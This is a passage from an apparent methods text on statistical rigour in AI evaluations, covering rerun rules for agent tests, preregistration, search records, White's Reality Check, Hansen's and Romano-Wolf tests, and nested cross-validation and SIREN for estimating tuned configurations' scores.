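
The rule against reruns is harder to follow when the model works as an agent. An agent may fail a task because the model can't do it, or because the evaluator's code cut off the instructions. In the second case, evaluators learn almost nothing about the model from the failure.

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a procedure in which evaluators would improve an agent on a suite of development tasks, score it on a separate test suite, and repair some of the failures in that final run. METR wanted the test score to represent what the model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement, so its target was closer to $M$, the most that someone could get from the model, than to the agent's existing accuracy. The procedure sorted failures into three classes.

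| Class | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, unrelated to underlying ability, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug truncates the instructions | Repair it |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on these tasks, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repair it, or work on it during development and leave what remains |

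Evaluators could repair a failure by fixing the underlying problem and rerunning the task, by correcting the one mistake and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. During development, they would keep working until they had dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new ones kept appearing.

Many of these repairs are data snooping in White's sense. The evaluator looks at the test results to decide what to change, then scores the changed agent on the same tasks. The effect can be large. Suppose an agent passes 25 of 50 test tasks, and eight of the failures look spurious. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the score is 50%. If the evaluator reruns them after a repair and the agent passes four, the score rises to 58%. Counting all eight as successes gives 66%, but this assumes that the agent would have done everything else in those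 tasks correctly.

Misclassifying ordinary failures as spurious also raises the score, because a rerun gives the agent a second chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task on every run. If the evaluator mistakes a fifth of the agent's ordinary failures for spurious ones and reruns them, the expected score rises from 50% to 55% even though the agent hasn't improved.

Some reruns are not snooping, however. If a server goes down in the middle of a task, the evaluator has no measurement for that task, and running it again fills the gap. This does no harm if the evaluator wrote the rule beforehand and reruns every such task regardless of the score. (Some care is still needed, because long tasks are more exposed to crashes and may also be harder.) A refusal, by contrast, is a result of the frozen configuration, so removing it creates a new configuration, which the evaluator has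 then tried only on the tasks where the old one failed.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, so a repaired score may estimate $M$ better, but it is a poor estimate of how often the tested agent succeeds.

METR worried that a developer might use discretion over reruns to lower a model's score, so it deliberately set stricter conditions for redoing a suspicious success than for repairing a failure. An outside reviewer would read the transcripts of the remaining failures and check that the evaluator had been entitled to leave them unrepaired. This protects well against understated scores, but someone who wanted a high score would face much less scrutiny.

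METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three classes behave as described, and it called its recommendations reasoned guesses. The Network, in more recent guidance, still allows for reruns. It tells evaluators to document each problem, consider whether it warrants rerunning the affected part, and record what they changed. It also advises them to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones before the full run, which should catch many bugs before they reach the report set. The Network does not cover agent evaluations in this guidance, but it refers evaluators to METR's example protocol, among other documents.

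The evaluator can satisfy both aims by publishing two scores. The score before any repairs keeps the guarantee of the single untouched run, except for any reruns the crash rule allows. The repaired score, published with a list of every repair, gives an idea of what a little more work might achieve. To get an unbiased score for the repaired agent, the evaluator has to run it on tasks that played no part in the repairs.

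### Preregistration and the search record

A record of the search is useful even though an untouched report set makes the length of the search irrelevant, because a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the report set was untouched. The record also shows how hard the evaluator searched, which matters to anyone who wants to know how close the score comes to $M$ or to compare two models. If some report tasks turn out to have leaked into the tuning, the evaluator can go back to the tuning scores and correct those, but only if the record includes every configuration's result on every task.

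For each configuration, the search record should contain:

- the complete settings, the model version, the provider and the version of the evaluation code;
- the tasks it ran on and its score on each run of each task;
- the purpose of the run: debugging, tuning or final;
- what the evaluator changed from the previous configuration, and why;
- the reason for keeping or discarding it.

The Network asks for nearly all of this. It includes the provider because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. It adds that a model's answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, so the settings alone may not be enough to reproduce a score.

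The record should also include unsuccessful attempts. AISI researchers report negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat work that has failed. AISI's elicitation checklist also includes establishing a baseline, specifying the type of analysis, running a pilot study and guarding against leaks between the tuning and test data.

Published evaluations fall far short of this standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 reported results from public sources. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. These settings describe only the configuration that produced the published score, and readers who can't reconstruct that configuration are unlikely to learn which others were tried.

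Preregistration means committing to a plan before seeing the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose it as a defence against selective reporting, such as publishing only the benchmarks or metrics that make a system look good. In their protocol, the evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and then registers it. The evaluator can change the plan later but has to document and justify each deviation. The Network describes a more demanding version, in which evaluators draft, review and approve the experiments and even the draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing.

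Nobody can register the winning prompt before the search has found it. An evaluator who tunes therefore needs two registrations. The one before tuning covers everything that doesn't depend on the results:

- how the evaluator will split the tasks, and which families stay together;
- the baseline configuration;
- the budget for the search and the rule for choosing the winner;
- the metric, the number of runs per task and any decision threshold;
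- the circumstances that justify rerunning or excluding a task.

The other registration contains the frozen configuration, and the evaluator makes it after tuning but before the final run. To keep the prompt secret, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the configuration file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the prompt.

Registration alone doesn't remove selection optimism. If the university announces that it will try 20 prompts on 200 essays and publish the best score, and then does so, the score will be just as inflated as if it had announced nothing. The plan has to include a report set or a correction for the number of prompts.

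Evaluators also need a rule for correcting mistakes in the tasks. Suppose the university finds, after splitting the essays, that a marker recorded some grades wrongly. If it corrects only the essays on which its favourite prompt failed, it will inflate that prompt's score. It is safer to recheck every essay in the set without looking at any prompt's results. In their reporting checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to state what rules govern such revisions, how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping, and any departures from the plan during the run.

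An evaluator can publish the splitting rule, the settings and the scores while keeping the report tasks private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. AISI notes in its summary of that advice that evaluators may withhold sensitive material, such as cyber test data, to prevent misuse and to keep the tasks out of future training data.

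Another option is for an outside body to hold the report tasks, so that developers can't see them and the body can count how many times each developer asks for a score. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST is setting up a programme that will score models on blind test data, beginning with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

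## Testing the best of a recorded list of configurations

Some evaluators finish a search with no untouched tasks left for a report set. If they recorded every configuration's result on every task, they can still test whether the best configuration truly beats the baseline. The Bonferroni correction would work, but it is stricter than necessary when the configurations resemble each other. White's Reality Check (2000) uses the recorded results to estimate how large a gain luck alone tends to give the best configuration on that list.

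Suppose the university now has 300 marked essays. It has tried 12 new prompts on all of them and compared each prompt with its old one, the baseline. The best new prompt matches the human markers 7 percentage points more often than the baseline, and the standard error of this gain is 2.6 points.

### The Reality Check step by step

The null hypothesis is that no configuration on the list has a higher true success rate than the baseline. For configurations $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and baseline $a_0$, it reads

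$$H_0:\quad \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \mathbb{E}_W\left[\mu(W,a_k)-\mu(W,a_0)\right]\le 0.$$

For an evaluation on $n$ separate tasks, the test goes as follows:

1. On each task $i$, subtract the baseline's score from the score of configuration $k$. Call the difference $d_{k,i}$. If there were several runs per task, average them before subtracting.
2. Average the differences over all tasks to get each configuration's gain, $\bar d_k$.
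3. Take the largest scaled gain, $V=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
4. Draw a bootstrap resample of $n$ tasks and compute every configuration's gain on it, $\bar d^{*}_k$.
5. Recentre by subtracting each configuration's original gain, and take the largest result, $V^{*}=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d^{*}_k-\bar d_k)$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times. White suggests 500 or 1,000 repetitions. The p-value is the share of the simulated maxima $V^{*}$ that exceed $V$.

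Here is one resample for three of the prompts.

| Prompt | Gain on the original essays | Gain on the resample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 8.3 | +1.3 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.0 | 1.7 | +3.7 |

The largest difference is 3.7 points, from prompt C. This is less than the 7 points that prompt A gained on the original essays, so this resample doesn't add to the p-value. (The factor $\sqrt{n}$ is the same on both sides of the comparison and makes no difference here. White needs it for the theory.)

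Prompt A gained 7 points on the original essays, so its gains on the resamples scatter around 7, and about half of them are larger. Without recentring, the p-value would be at least about one half, however good the prompt was. Recentring subtracts the original gain and leaves only the scatter, which shows how far luck could have moved the result of a prompt whose true gain was zero.

The resampling has to include every configuration, because any of them could have scored highest by luck. Resampling only the winner gives what White calls the naive p-value, which ignores the search. The configurations also have to share the same resampled tasks. Suppose the 12 prompts differed only in punctuation and always produced identical grades, so that they amounted to a single attempt. With shared resamples, their gains would be equal in every resample, and the test would correctly give the p-value for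 one attempt, 0.0036. With a separate resample for each prompt, the test would treat them as 12 independent attempts and give 0.042.

### Days, tasks and families of tasks

White developed the test for economic data, in which one day's value can depend on the previous day's. If volatile days tend to follow each other, drawing days one at a time breaks up these runs and can lead to a wrong estimate of how much an average varies. White therefore draws blocks of consecutive days. The blocks vary randomly in length, and the researcher sets the average length according to how long the dependence lasts.

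Independent tasks have no meaningful order, so the evaluator can draw them one at a time. This is the ordinary bootstrap, equivalent to using blocks of length one. White notes that the test also applies directly to fixed models scored on hold-out data. For example, a researcher who used a hold-out set to choose the size of a neural network can test whether the network truly improves on a simpler model. An evaluator who chose a prompt by its score on a set of tasks is in nearly the same position.

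Related tasks should be resampled together, as runs of days are. If the 300 essays answer 60 assignments, with five essays on each, the evaluator should draw 60 assignments at random with replacement and include all five essays each time an assignment is drawn. If gains on essays from the same assignment have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the example rises from 2.6 to 3.9 points, so a gain of 7 points is much weaker evidence of an improvement.

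### Twelve prompts on 300 essays

If the essays are independent, the 7-point gain has a standard error of 2.6, which puts it 2.69 standard errors above zero. If the university had fixed this one prompt in advance, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.0036. The p-value corrected for choosing the best of 12 gains depends on how strongly those gains are correlated. The table assumes that the gains are normally distributed with equal standard errors.

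| Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0036 |
| Joint test, correlation 0.8 between gains | 0.018 |
| Joint test, correlation 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Joint test, independent gains | 0.042 |
| Bonferroni | 0.043 |

A correlation of 0.5 between gains is a sensible default because all 12 prompts are compared with the same baseline. If the old prompt scored low by chance on these essays, every new prompt looks better than it is. Suppose every score, including the baseline's, has the same standard error, and every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$. Then the variance of each gain is $2(1-\rho)\,\text{SE}^2$ and the covariance of any two gains is $(1-\rho)\,\text{SE}^2$, so their correlation is 0.5 whatever the value of $\rho$. The correlation is higher if the new prompts resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline, as they often do when they are variations on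 one idea.

If the correlation is 0.5 and no prompt truly differs from the baseline, the largest of the 12 gains averages 3.0 points. It exceeds 6.5 points in 5% of searches and 7 points in about 3%. The university can therefore conclude, at the usual 0.05 level, that its best prompt beats the old one. If the essays came in families of five as described above, the p-value would be about 0.21, and the university could not draw that conclusion.

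An untouched report set would have required about the same gain. If the university had tuned on 150 essays and reported on the other 150, the gain would have had a standard error of 3.7 points, and the frozen prompt would have needed a gain of 6.0 points to pass, compared with 6.5 for the corrected test on all 300 essays. The split would also have given an unbiased estimate of the gain and needed no search record. An evaluator who can still split the tasks therefore has little reason to plan on using the Reality Check.

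A longer list can matter far more. White tried to forecast the daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from every combination of three indicators out of 29, which gave 3,654 models. The best one correctly predicted the direction of the market on 54.7% of 758 days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. Its naive p-value was 0.0036, by coincidence the same as in the essay example, but the Reality Check gave 0.204. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and capped the result at 1. The Reality Check raised the p-value much less because it accounted for the correlations between the models.

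White also tracked the p-value as the search went on. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, sometimes staying flat for short stretches because many models made similar forecasts. An evaluator could keep the same kind of record, but stopping the search as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 would make a false claim more likely, because the required gain is lower early in a search and each new prompt brings another chance to pass. If 12 prompts had independent gains and none truly beat the baseline, an evaluator who stopped at the first significant result would make a false claim in about 15% of searches.

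### Weak configurations and noisy ones

The Reality Check calculates its p-value by assuming that every configuration is exactly as good as the baseline. Of the cases the null hypothesis allows, this is the one in which luck is most likely to produce a large gain. The assumption guards against false positives but makes the test too strict when some configurations are much worse than the baseline.

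Suppose an automatic tuner adds 88 careless rewrites to the university's 12 prompts, and each rewrite is truly 15 points worse than the baseline. None of them had a realistic chance of showing a 7-point gain, but recentring treats each one as level with the baseline when the maxima are simulated. If their gains have the same standard errors and correlations as the others, the best prompt's p-value rises from 0.031 to about 0.12. The university can no longer claim an improvement, even though the evidence for that prompt hasn't changed. The Bonferroni correction has the same problem and would give 0.36.

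To fix this, the university needs a rule that applies to every configuration and doesn't depend on what the evaluator hopes to find. It can't just delete whichever prompts look weak, because deleting all but the best would bring back the naive p-value.

The econometrician Peter Reinhard Hansen published a test for superior predictive ability in 2005. Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* that Hansen's test differs from White's by reducing the influence of configurations that are significantly worse than the baseline and by dividing each gain by its standard error.

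Hansen achieves the first by recentring selectively. A configuration counts as clearly worse than the baseline if

$$\frac{\bar d_k}{\widehat{\text{SE}}_k} < -\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}.$$

With 300 tasks, the limit is 1.87 standard errors below zero. The evaluator still subtracts the original gain for configurations above the limit, but subtracts nothing for those below it. A prompt that scored 15 points below the baseline therefore stays around 15 points below it in the resamples and almost never supplies the largest value. The 88 careless rewrites then have almost no effect on the test, and the p-value returns to about 0.031. With 300 tasks, a prompt that truly ties with the baseline falls below the limit by chance only about 3% of the time, and less often with more tasks.

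Dividing each gain by its standard error, which statisticians call studentizing, keeps a configuration with a noisy gain from hiding strong evidence for another. Suppose a new prompt makes a small change to the instructions and gains 4 points. Its standard error is only 1.2 points because it gives the same result as the baseline on nearly every essay. The gain is 3.3 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence. A second configuration uses a completely different agent program. It gains nothing overall but succeeds on very different essays, so its standard error is 4 points. The Reality Check compares unscaled gains, and chance alone gives the second configuration a gain above 4 points in 16% of resamples, so the p-value is at least about 0.16. When the evaluator divides each gain by its own standard error, the p-value is about 0.001.

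For independent tasks, the standard error comes from the differences on each task:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}_k=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_{k,i}-\bar d_k)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

Hansen uses the original data's standard errors in every resample. Romano and Wolf recommend recalculating them from each resample, because the evaluator also has to estimate them from the original data. Romano and Wolf (2003), in a working paper of the same title, point out that studentizing doesn't always make the test more powerful, but that without it the power is spread unevenly across the configurations. A precisely measured configuration then has to clear a margin set largely by the noisy ones, as happened to the new prompt above.

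For AI evaluations, both changes are worth making by default. Searches often include some poor configurations, and an automatic tuner may produce many. Standard errors also vary widely, because some settings affect only a few tasks and others affect most.

### Naming every configuration that beats the baseline

Hansen's test and the Reality Check both assess whether the best configuration beats the baseline, but an evaluator may also want to know which others do. For instance, the university might prefer a cheaper or shorter prompt to the top scorer, as long as that prompt truly improves on the old one.

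Romano and Wolf designed a stepwise method for this. It controls the familywise error rate, so the chance of naming even one configuration that isn't truly better stays at about 5% or less:

1. Divide each configuration's gain by its standard error and rank the results.
2. Resample the tasks at least 1,000 times. In each resample, recentre every gain, divide it by its standard error and record the largest result.
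3. Use the value that 95% of these maxima stay below as the hurdle. Name every configuration whose original result exceeds it.
4. Remove the named configurations from the list and calculate a new hurdle from the remaining ones, using the same resamples.
5. Name any configuration that clears the new hurdle, and continue until a step adds no names.

Suppose the 12 prompts had instead gained 9.0, 8.3, 8.0, 7.3, 6.7, 6.3 and 5.0 points, with the other five below 3. Every standard error is 2.6 points and every correlation between gains is 0.5. The first hurdle is 2.50 standard errors, or 6.5 points, and five prompts clear it. A large gain by chance is less likely among the remaining seven prompts, so the hurdle falls to 2.34 standard errors, or 6.1 points, and the prompt with a gain of 6.3 passes. The hurdle for the remaining six is 6.0 points. The prompt with a gain of 5.0 fails, so the procedure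 stops with six prompts having passed.

A simpler stepwise method, which Holm published in 1979, uses only the separate p-values and, like the Bonferroni correction, ignores the correlations. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/12$, the next with $0.05/11$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The four methods would identify the following numbers of prompts.

| | Allows for any correlations | Uses the actual correlations |
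|---|---|---|
| One step | Bonferroni: 4 | Reality Check, extended to all prompts: 5 |
| Stepwise | Holm: 5 | Romano and Wolf: 6 |

Lowering the hurdle after each success still keeps the chance of any false claim to about 5%. Suppose some of the prompts are truly no better than the baseline. When the first of these clears a hurdle, all of them are still on the list, so the hurdle is at least as high as one calculated from those prompts alone. Luck would carry any of them over a hurdle calculated that way in only about 5% of searches.

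This reasoning holds for any mixture of good and bad configurations. Romano and Wolf note that White proved control of the error rate only for the case where no configuration beats the benchmark. That is enough to support a claim that some configuration is better, but an evaluator who publishes a list of the better configurations needs control for any mixture. Both guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as the number of tasks grows. In White's early simulations, the Reality Check usually, but not always, produced fewer false claims than its nominal level allowed.

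### A century of stock market rules

The best-known application of the Reality Check is to technical trading rules, which tell an investor when to buy or sell based on past prices and trading volumes. One simple rule is to buy when the price rises above its average over the past 50 days. In 1992 Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron tested 26 such rules on values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, from 1897 to 1986. Every rule beat the benchmark of staying out of the market.

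The researchers hadn't selected these 26 from a larger set of their own, and they reported all the results. But in 1999, Sullivan, Timmermann and White pointed out a remaining problem in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. Over the decades, investors had presumably tried thousands of rules on the same price history, remembered those that worked and forgotten the rest. Even a careful researcher who tested only a few well-known rules would be testing rules selected by that search. The same could happen to an evaluator who borrows a prompting trick that became popular because it did well on a public benchmark, and then tests it on that benchmark.

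Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules investors might have considered. They took five types of rule from academic studies and books on trading and varied the settings over wide ranges, producing 7,846 rules. They then compared the best rule's p-value when tested alone with its p-value after the Reality Check.

| Data | Best rule's annual return | p-value, best rule alone | p-value, corrected for 7,846 rules |
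|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1996 | 17.2% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, and they are cheap to trade. On these data, the best rule appeared to earn more than 9% a year, with a p-value below the conventional 0.05. Once the test accounted for the other rules, the result was not at all unusual. The contrast was even greater when rules were ranked by the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The best rule's p-value was below 0.002 when it was tested alone and 0.987 after correcting for the other rules.

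The full-century result shows that a real pattern can survive a correction for thousands of attempts. Over 27,069 days of data, the best rule's gain was too large to explain by luck, even in a search of 7,846 rules. But the pattern didn't last. The best rule through 1986, which used a five-day average, returned only 2.8% a year over the next ten years, with a p-value of 0.32. One explanation the researchers offer is that markets had become more efficient as computing became cheaper and trading costs fell. A corrected p-value supports a claim about the conditions that produced the data, and those conditions can change.

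The correction also does not fix measurement errors. The trading study assumed that an investor could buy at the closing price that triggered the signal. When the researchers delayed each trade by a day, the best rule's return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%, though it remained highly significant. An AI evaluation with a faulty grader would have a similar problem, because a prompt that exploits the fault gains points on every resample.

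### What the list has to contain

The Reality Check, Hansen's test and the stepwise method correct only for the configurations on the list. In the essay example, if the evaluator had forgotten nine of the 12 prompts, the joint test would have given a p-value of 0.010 instead of 0.031. An evaluator could easily make this omission in good faith, since people tend to remember the prompts that worked.

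Missing entries distort the test more when they differ from the recorded ones. Sullivan and colleagues argued that if investors had searched more rules than the 7,846 on their list, this could have distorted their result only if the missing rules did not greatly improve on the best listed rule and had returns largely unrelated to those of the listed rules. Losing a few variations on a recorded prompt therefore matters little, but losing a whole line of attempts, such as every configuration that used a different agent program, is more serious.

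The list should also include other people's attempts on the same tasks, if those attempts influenced the choice. This is difficult because other teams rarely publish their results task by task. White describes a way for teams to cooperate without publishing these results. If everyone agrees on the data, the baseline and the random resamples in advance, each team only has to pass on the largest gain so far and the largest recentred gain in each resample. The next team adds its own configurations and updates these maxima. With 1,000 resamples, each team passes on 1,001 numbers, however many configurations the teams have tried. For a public benchmark, the organisers could collect these numbers.

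Even a complete list isn't enough if the evaluator used earlier scores to choose later configurations. The bootstrap simulates drawing different tasks but keeps the configurations fixed, whereas in an adaptive search, different tasks would have led the evaluator to write different prompts. Suppose the university reads the essays it misgraded with its prompt and pastes the correct grades into the instructions. The new prompt would score nearly 100% on the 300 essays and on every resample, because each resample contains only those essays. The p-value would be close to zero even though the prompt is no better on new essays. Less extreme edits have a smaller effect of the same kind. The tests in this section suit a list that the evaluator wrote before seeing any scores, such as a grid of prompts, temperatures and token budgets. When the list is missing or the search was adaptive, the evaluator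 needs other corrections.

The baseline should also be fixed before the search. If the university tried 13 prompts and then called the worst one its baseline, the test wouldn't correct for this second selection, and nearly any prompt could look like an improvement.

A significant result shows that the winner is better than the baseline, but not by how much. The university's best prompt had a p-value of 0.031, but its measured gain of 7 points probably includes some luck, because it was the best of 12. Romano and Wolf show that the first step of their method also gives a lower limit for each configuration's gain, and that all the limits hold at once with 95% confidence. To get the limit, the evaluator multiplies the first hurdle by the configuration's standard error and subtracts the result from its measured gain. For the university's best prompt, the limit is $7-2.50\times2.6$, or 0.5 points,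 so the university can be fairly confident that the new prompt improves on the old one by at least half a point. If switching prompts is only worthwhile for a gain of 3 points or more, the university needs an estimate of the gain itself, which it can get by splitting the tasks repeatedly.

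## Estimating the selected configuration's score with repeated splits

With only 200 essays, the university can't easily set aside enough for a report set. Repeated splitting lets it use every essay for both choosing and scoring, as long as it doesn't use any essay for both in the same split.

### Repeating the choice inside each split

Nested cross-validation has four steps:

1. Divide the tasks into groups of equal size, say five, and keep related tasks in the same group.
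2. Set one group aside and run the whole selection procedure on the other four.
3. Score the chosen configuration on the group that was set aside.
4. Do this for each group in turn and average the five scores.

Suppose the university has tried 20 prompts on all 200 essays. Prompt C came first with 115 matches (57.5%), and prompts H and M tied for second with 114. Nested cross-validation might go like this.

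| Split | Best prompt on the 160 essays | Its score there | Its score on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | C | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| 3 | H | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| 4 | C | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 5 | M | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Average | | 58.0% | 54.5% |

The estimate is 54.5%, three points below C's score on all 200 essays.

Three different prompts contributed to the 54.5%, although the university will use only C. The figure estimates how well picking the best of 20 prompts usually turns out, not how accurate C is. If C had won all five splits, its held-out scores would have covered each essay exactly once, and the average would have been 57.5%, with no correction for selection. Over many sets of essays, cases where one lucky prompt wins every split are balanced by others where the winner keeps changing and does badly on the held-out essays, so this isn't a flaw in the method.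 But the balance holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for C.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that ordinary cross-validation has the same limitation. For standard linear regression with fixed inputs, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs would be just as informative about that model. The limitation is less severe when choosing among prompts. When one prompt is clearly the best, it wins nearly every time, so the procedure's average result is close to that prompt's accuracy.

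The estimate is also slightly pessimistic because each choice used 160 essays, while the university's final choice used 200. If the prompts' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the bias is only about 0.1 points.

Step 2 has to include everything that depended on the scores. If the university wrote its 20 prompts in advance, the search record already contains all the results, and the calculation is just arithmetic on them. An automatic tuner has to run again from the start in every split. Someone who rewrote the prompts by hand after reading all 200 essays can't repeat the search, because they can't forget what they read.

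The usual formula gives an error bar of 3.5 points, but this may be too low because the formula treats the 200 held-out results as independent. They aren't, because each essay also helped choose the prompts for the other four splits. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Choosing among 20 prompts depends much less on individual data points than fitting a model with 1,000 variables does, so any shortfall here is probably smaller.

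Bates and colleagues propose repeating the cross-validation on many subsets of the data to measure how inaccurate its estimates are. Confusingly, they call this nested cross-validation too. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that this requires many runs of cross-validation, each with many model fits. If every fit is a complete prompt search, the procedure would be impractical for most evaluators.

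### How SIREN works

SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, runs the tuner only once:

1. Run the tuner on its tuning set and freeze a shortlist of the configurations it kept.
2. Take a separate pool of tasks that the tuner never used.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Score every shortlisted configuration on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights.
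5. Average the configurations' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
7. Calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap that allows for the effect of selection.

If $S_k$ is the success rate of configuration $k$ on the scoring half, as a number between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$q_k=\frac{\exp(S_k/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(S_\ell/\tau)}.$$

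This formula is the softmax. Its temperature $\tau$, which is unrelated to a model's sampling temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer. Suppose two configurations score 30% and 40% on the scoring half and 32% and 37% on the held-out half. With $\tau=1$, their weights are about 0.475 and 0.525, and the result for this split is $0.475\times32+0.525\times37$, or 34.6%. This is the expected held-out score from picking one of the two at random with those probabilities. A hard choice, which puts all the weight on the top scorer, would have given 37%.

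Soft weights make the uncertainty easier to calculate because each task shifts them by a small amount that a formula can approximate, whereas under a hard choice a single task can flip the winner or have no effect on it. SIREN therefore calculates each task's contributions to the held-out scores and to the weights. The bootstrap multiplies each task's total contribution by a random number from a normal distribution and adds up the products. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of tasks, without any new model runs.

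Zhang and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations with two configurations and 500 tasks. With a hard choice, the 95% intervals contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with soft weights. The hard choice did worst when the true success rates differed by roughly four to five points, a gap small enough that the winner still changes from split to split but large enough that picking the wrong one matters. In an exact tie, either choice has the same true success rate, and with a large gap the better configuration nearly always wins. The bootstrap for a hard choice doesn't account for changes in the winner, and it underestimated the standard deviation by about 15% at worst.

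These simulations used a temperature of 0.1, which favours the top scorer far more than the temperature of 1 in the main experiments.

The intervals must also be centred correctly. In a simulation with 50 equally good configurations, the usual interval around the selected configuration's score was centred 4.3 points too high and contained the true rate 49.3% of the time. The SIREN interval contained it 94.4% of the time.

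### The experiments with real models

The main experiments used Math and Law questions from MMLU-Pro and 11 open-weight models. Two tuners, random search and DSPy (a framework that automatically optimises instructions and worked examples), each ran with four token budgets, giving 176 combinations of subject, model, tuner and budget. The tuners worked on 100 questions and kept a shortlist of ten configurations for random search or six for DSPy. The separate pools each held more than 1,000 questions.

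For each combination, Zhang and colleagues computed a reference value by applying SIREN's weighting to 100,000 random splits of the pool. The table shows how many percentage points above or below this value the score was under each of three reporting methods. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Subject and tuner | Winner on the whole pool | Hard choice, held-out score | SIREN | Winner minus hard choice |
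|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 | 0.93 |

The reference value comes from applying SIREN's own rule to the same answers, with 100,000 splits instead of ten, so SIREN's estimate was bound to be close to it. Comparisons with this value therefore don't show that reporting the winner inflates the score by one to three points, or that SIREN removes nearly all of the inflation, although they appear to at first.

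The reference is also close to the plain average of the shortlist, because a temperature of 1 gives nearly equal weights. Few evaluators want to know that average. The winner's score describes the best configuration on the shortlist, so it would differ from the reference even without luck.

This difference can be large. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Math questions, the best prompt from a random search with the smallest budget scored 32.4%. Repeatedly choosing the top prompt on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half gave an average of 32.3%, so the winner's score was hardly inflated. The reference value was only 21.3%, because most of the shortlist did much worse. Someone who planned to use the best prompt and relied on the reference value would have underestimated its score by about 11 points.

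The held-out scores of the hard choices contain no selection optimism, so they help separate luck from the difference in target. For Math with random search, they exceeded the reference by 2.25 points, and this part of the 3.06-point difference comes from comparing top configurations with a near-average of the shortlist. The remaining 0.81 points combine the luck in the winner's score with a small loss from choosing on half as many questions. On this evidence, selection optimism was typically no more than about 0.7 to 0.9 points in any of the four rows.

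Zhang and colleagues themselves compare the methods with matched targets, judging each by the expected result of its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, compared with 1.85 and 0.24 against the shared reference. Both methods correctly identified whether tuning beat the default in 165 of the 176 combinations. So most of SIREN's apparent advantage came from the choice of reference.

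However, the matched comparison favours the winner too much. It treats the question pool as the entire population, draws simulated samples from it, and takes each chosen configuration's score on the full pool as its true score. A prompt that happened to suit these particular questions therefore counts as truly good. The 0.22 points leave out the effect of which questions happened to enter the pool, which is the effect that matters to someone who will use the prompt on new questions.

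An evaluator who intends to use the top configuration should select only the top-scoring configuration in each split, or lower the temperature until that configuration gets nearly all the weight. At a temperature of 0.02, scores of 30% and 40% get weights of 0.007 and 0.993. Both options make the interval less reliable near ties, because the weights jump when a different configuration takes the lead.

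SIREN also takes the shortlist from one completed search as given, so it doesn't measure how much another search might have differed. Zhang and colleagues examined this by rerunning a tuner ten times on Law questions with one model, Qwen3-8B. The soft-weighted score from a single run was 0.47 points below the average score of the configurations that the ten runs returned, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points below to 1.89 above. The interval is too wide to show whether the two quantities agree to within one point. Full nested cross-validation accounts for differences between searches, but it took 20 complete runs of the tuner in a separate experiment with the same model and subject. It gave 32.4%, and SIREN gave 32.7%.

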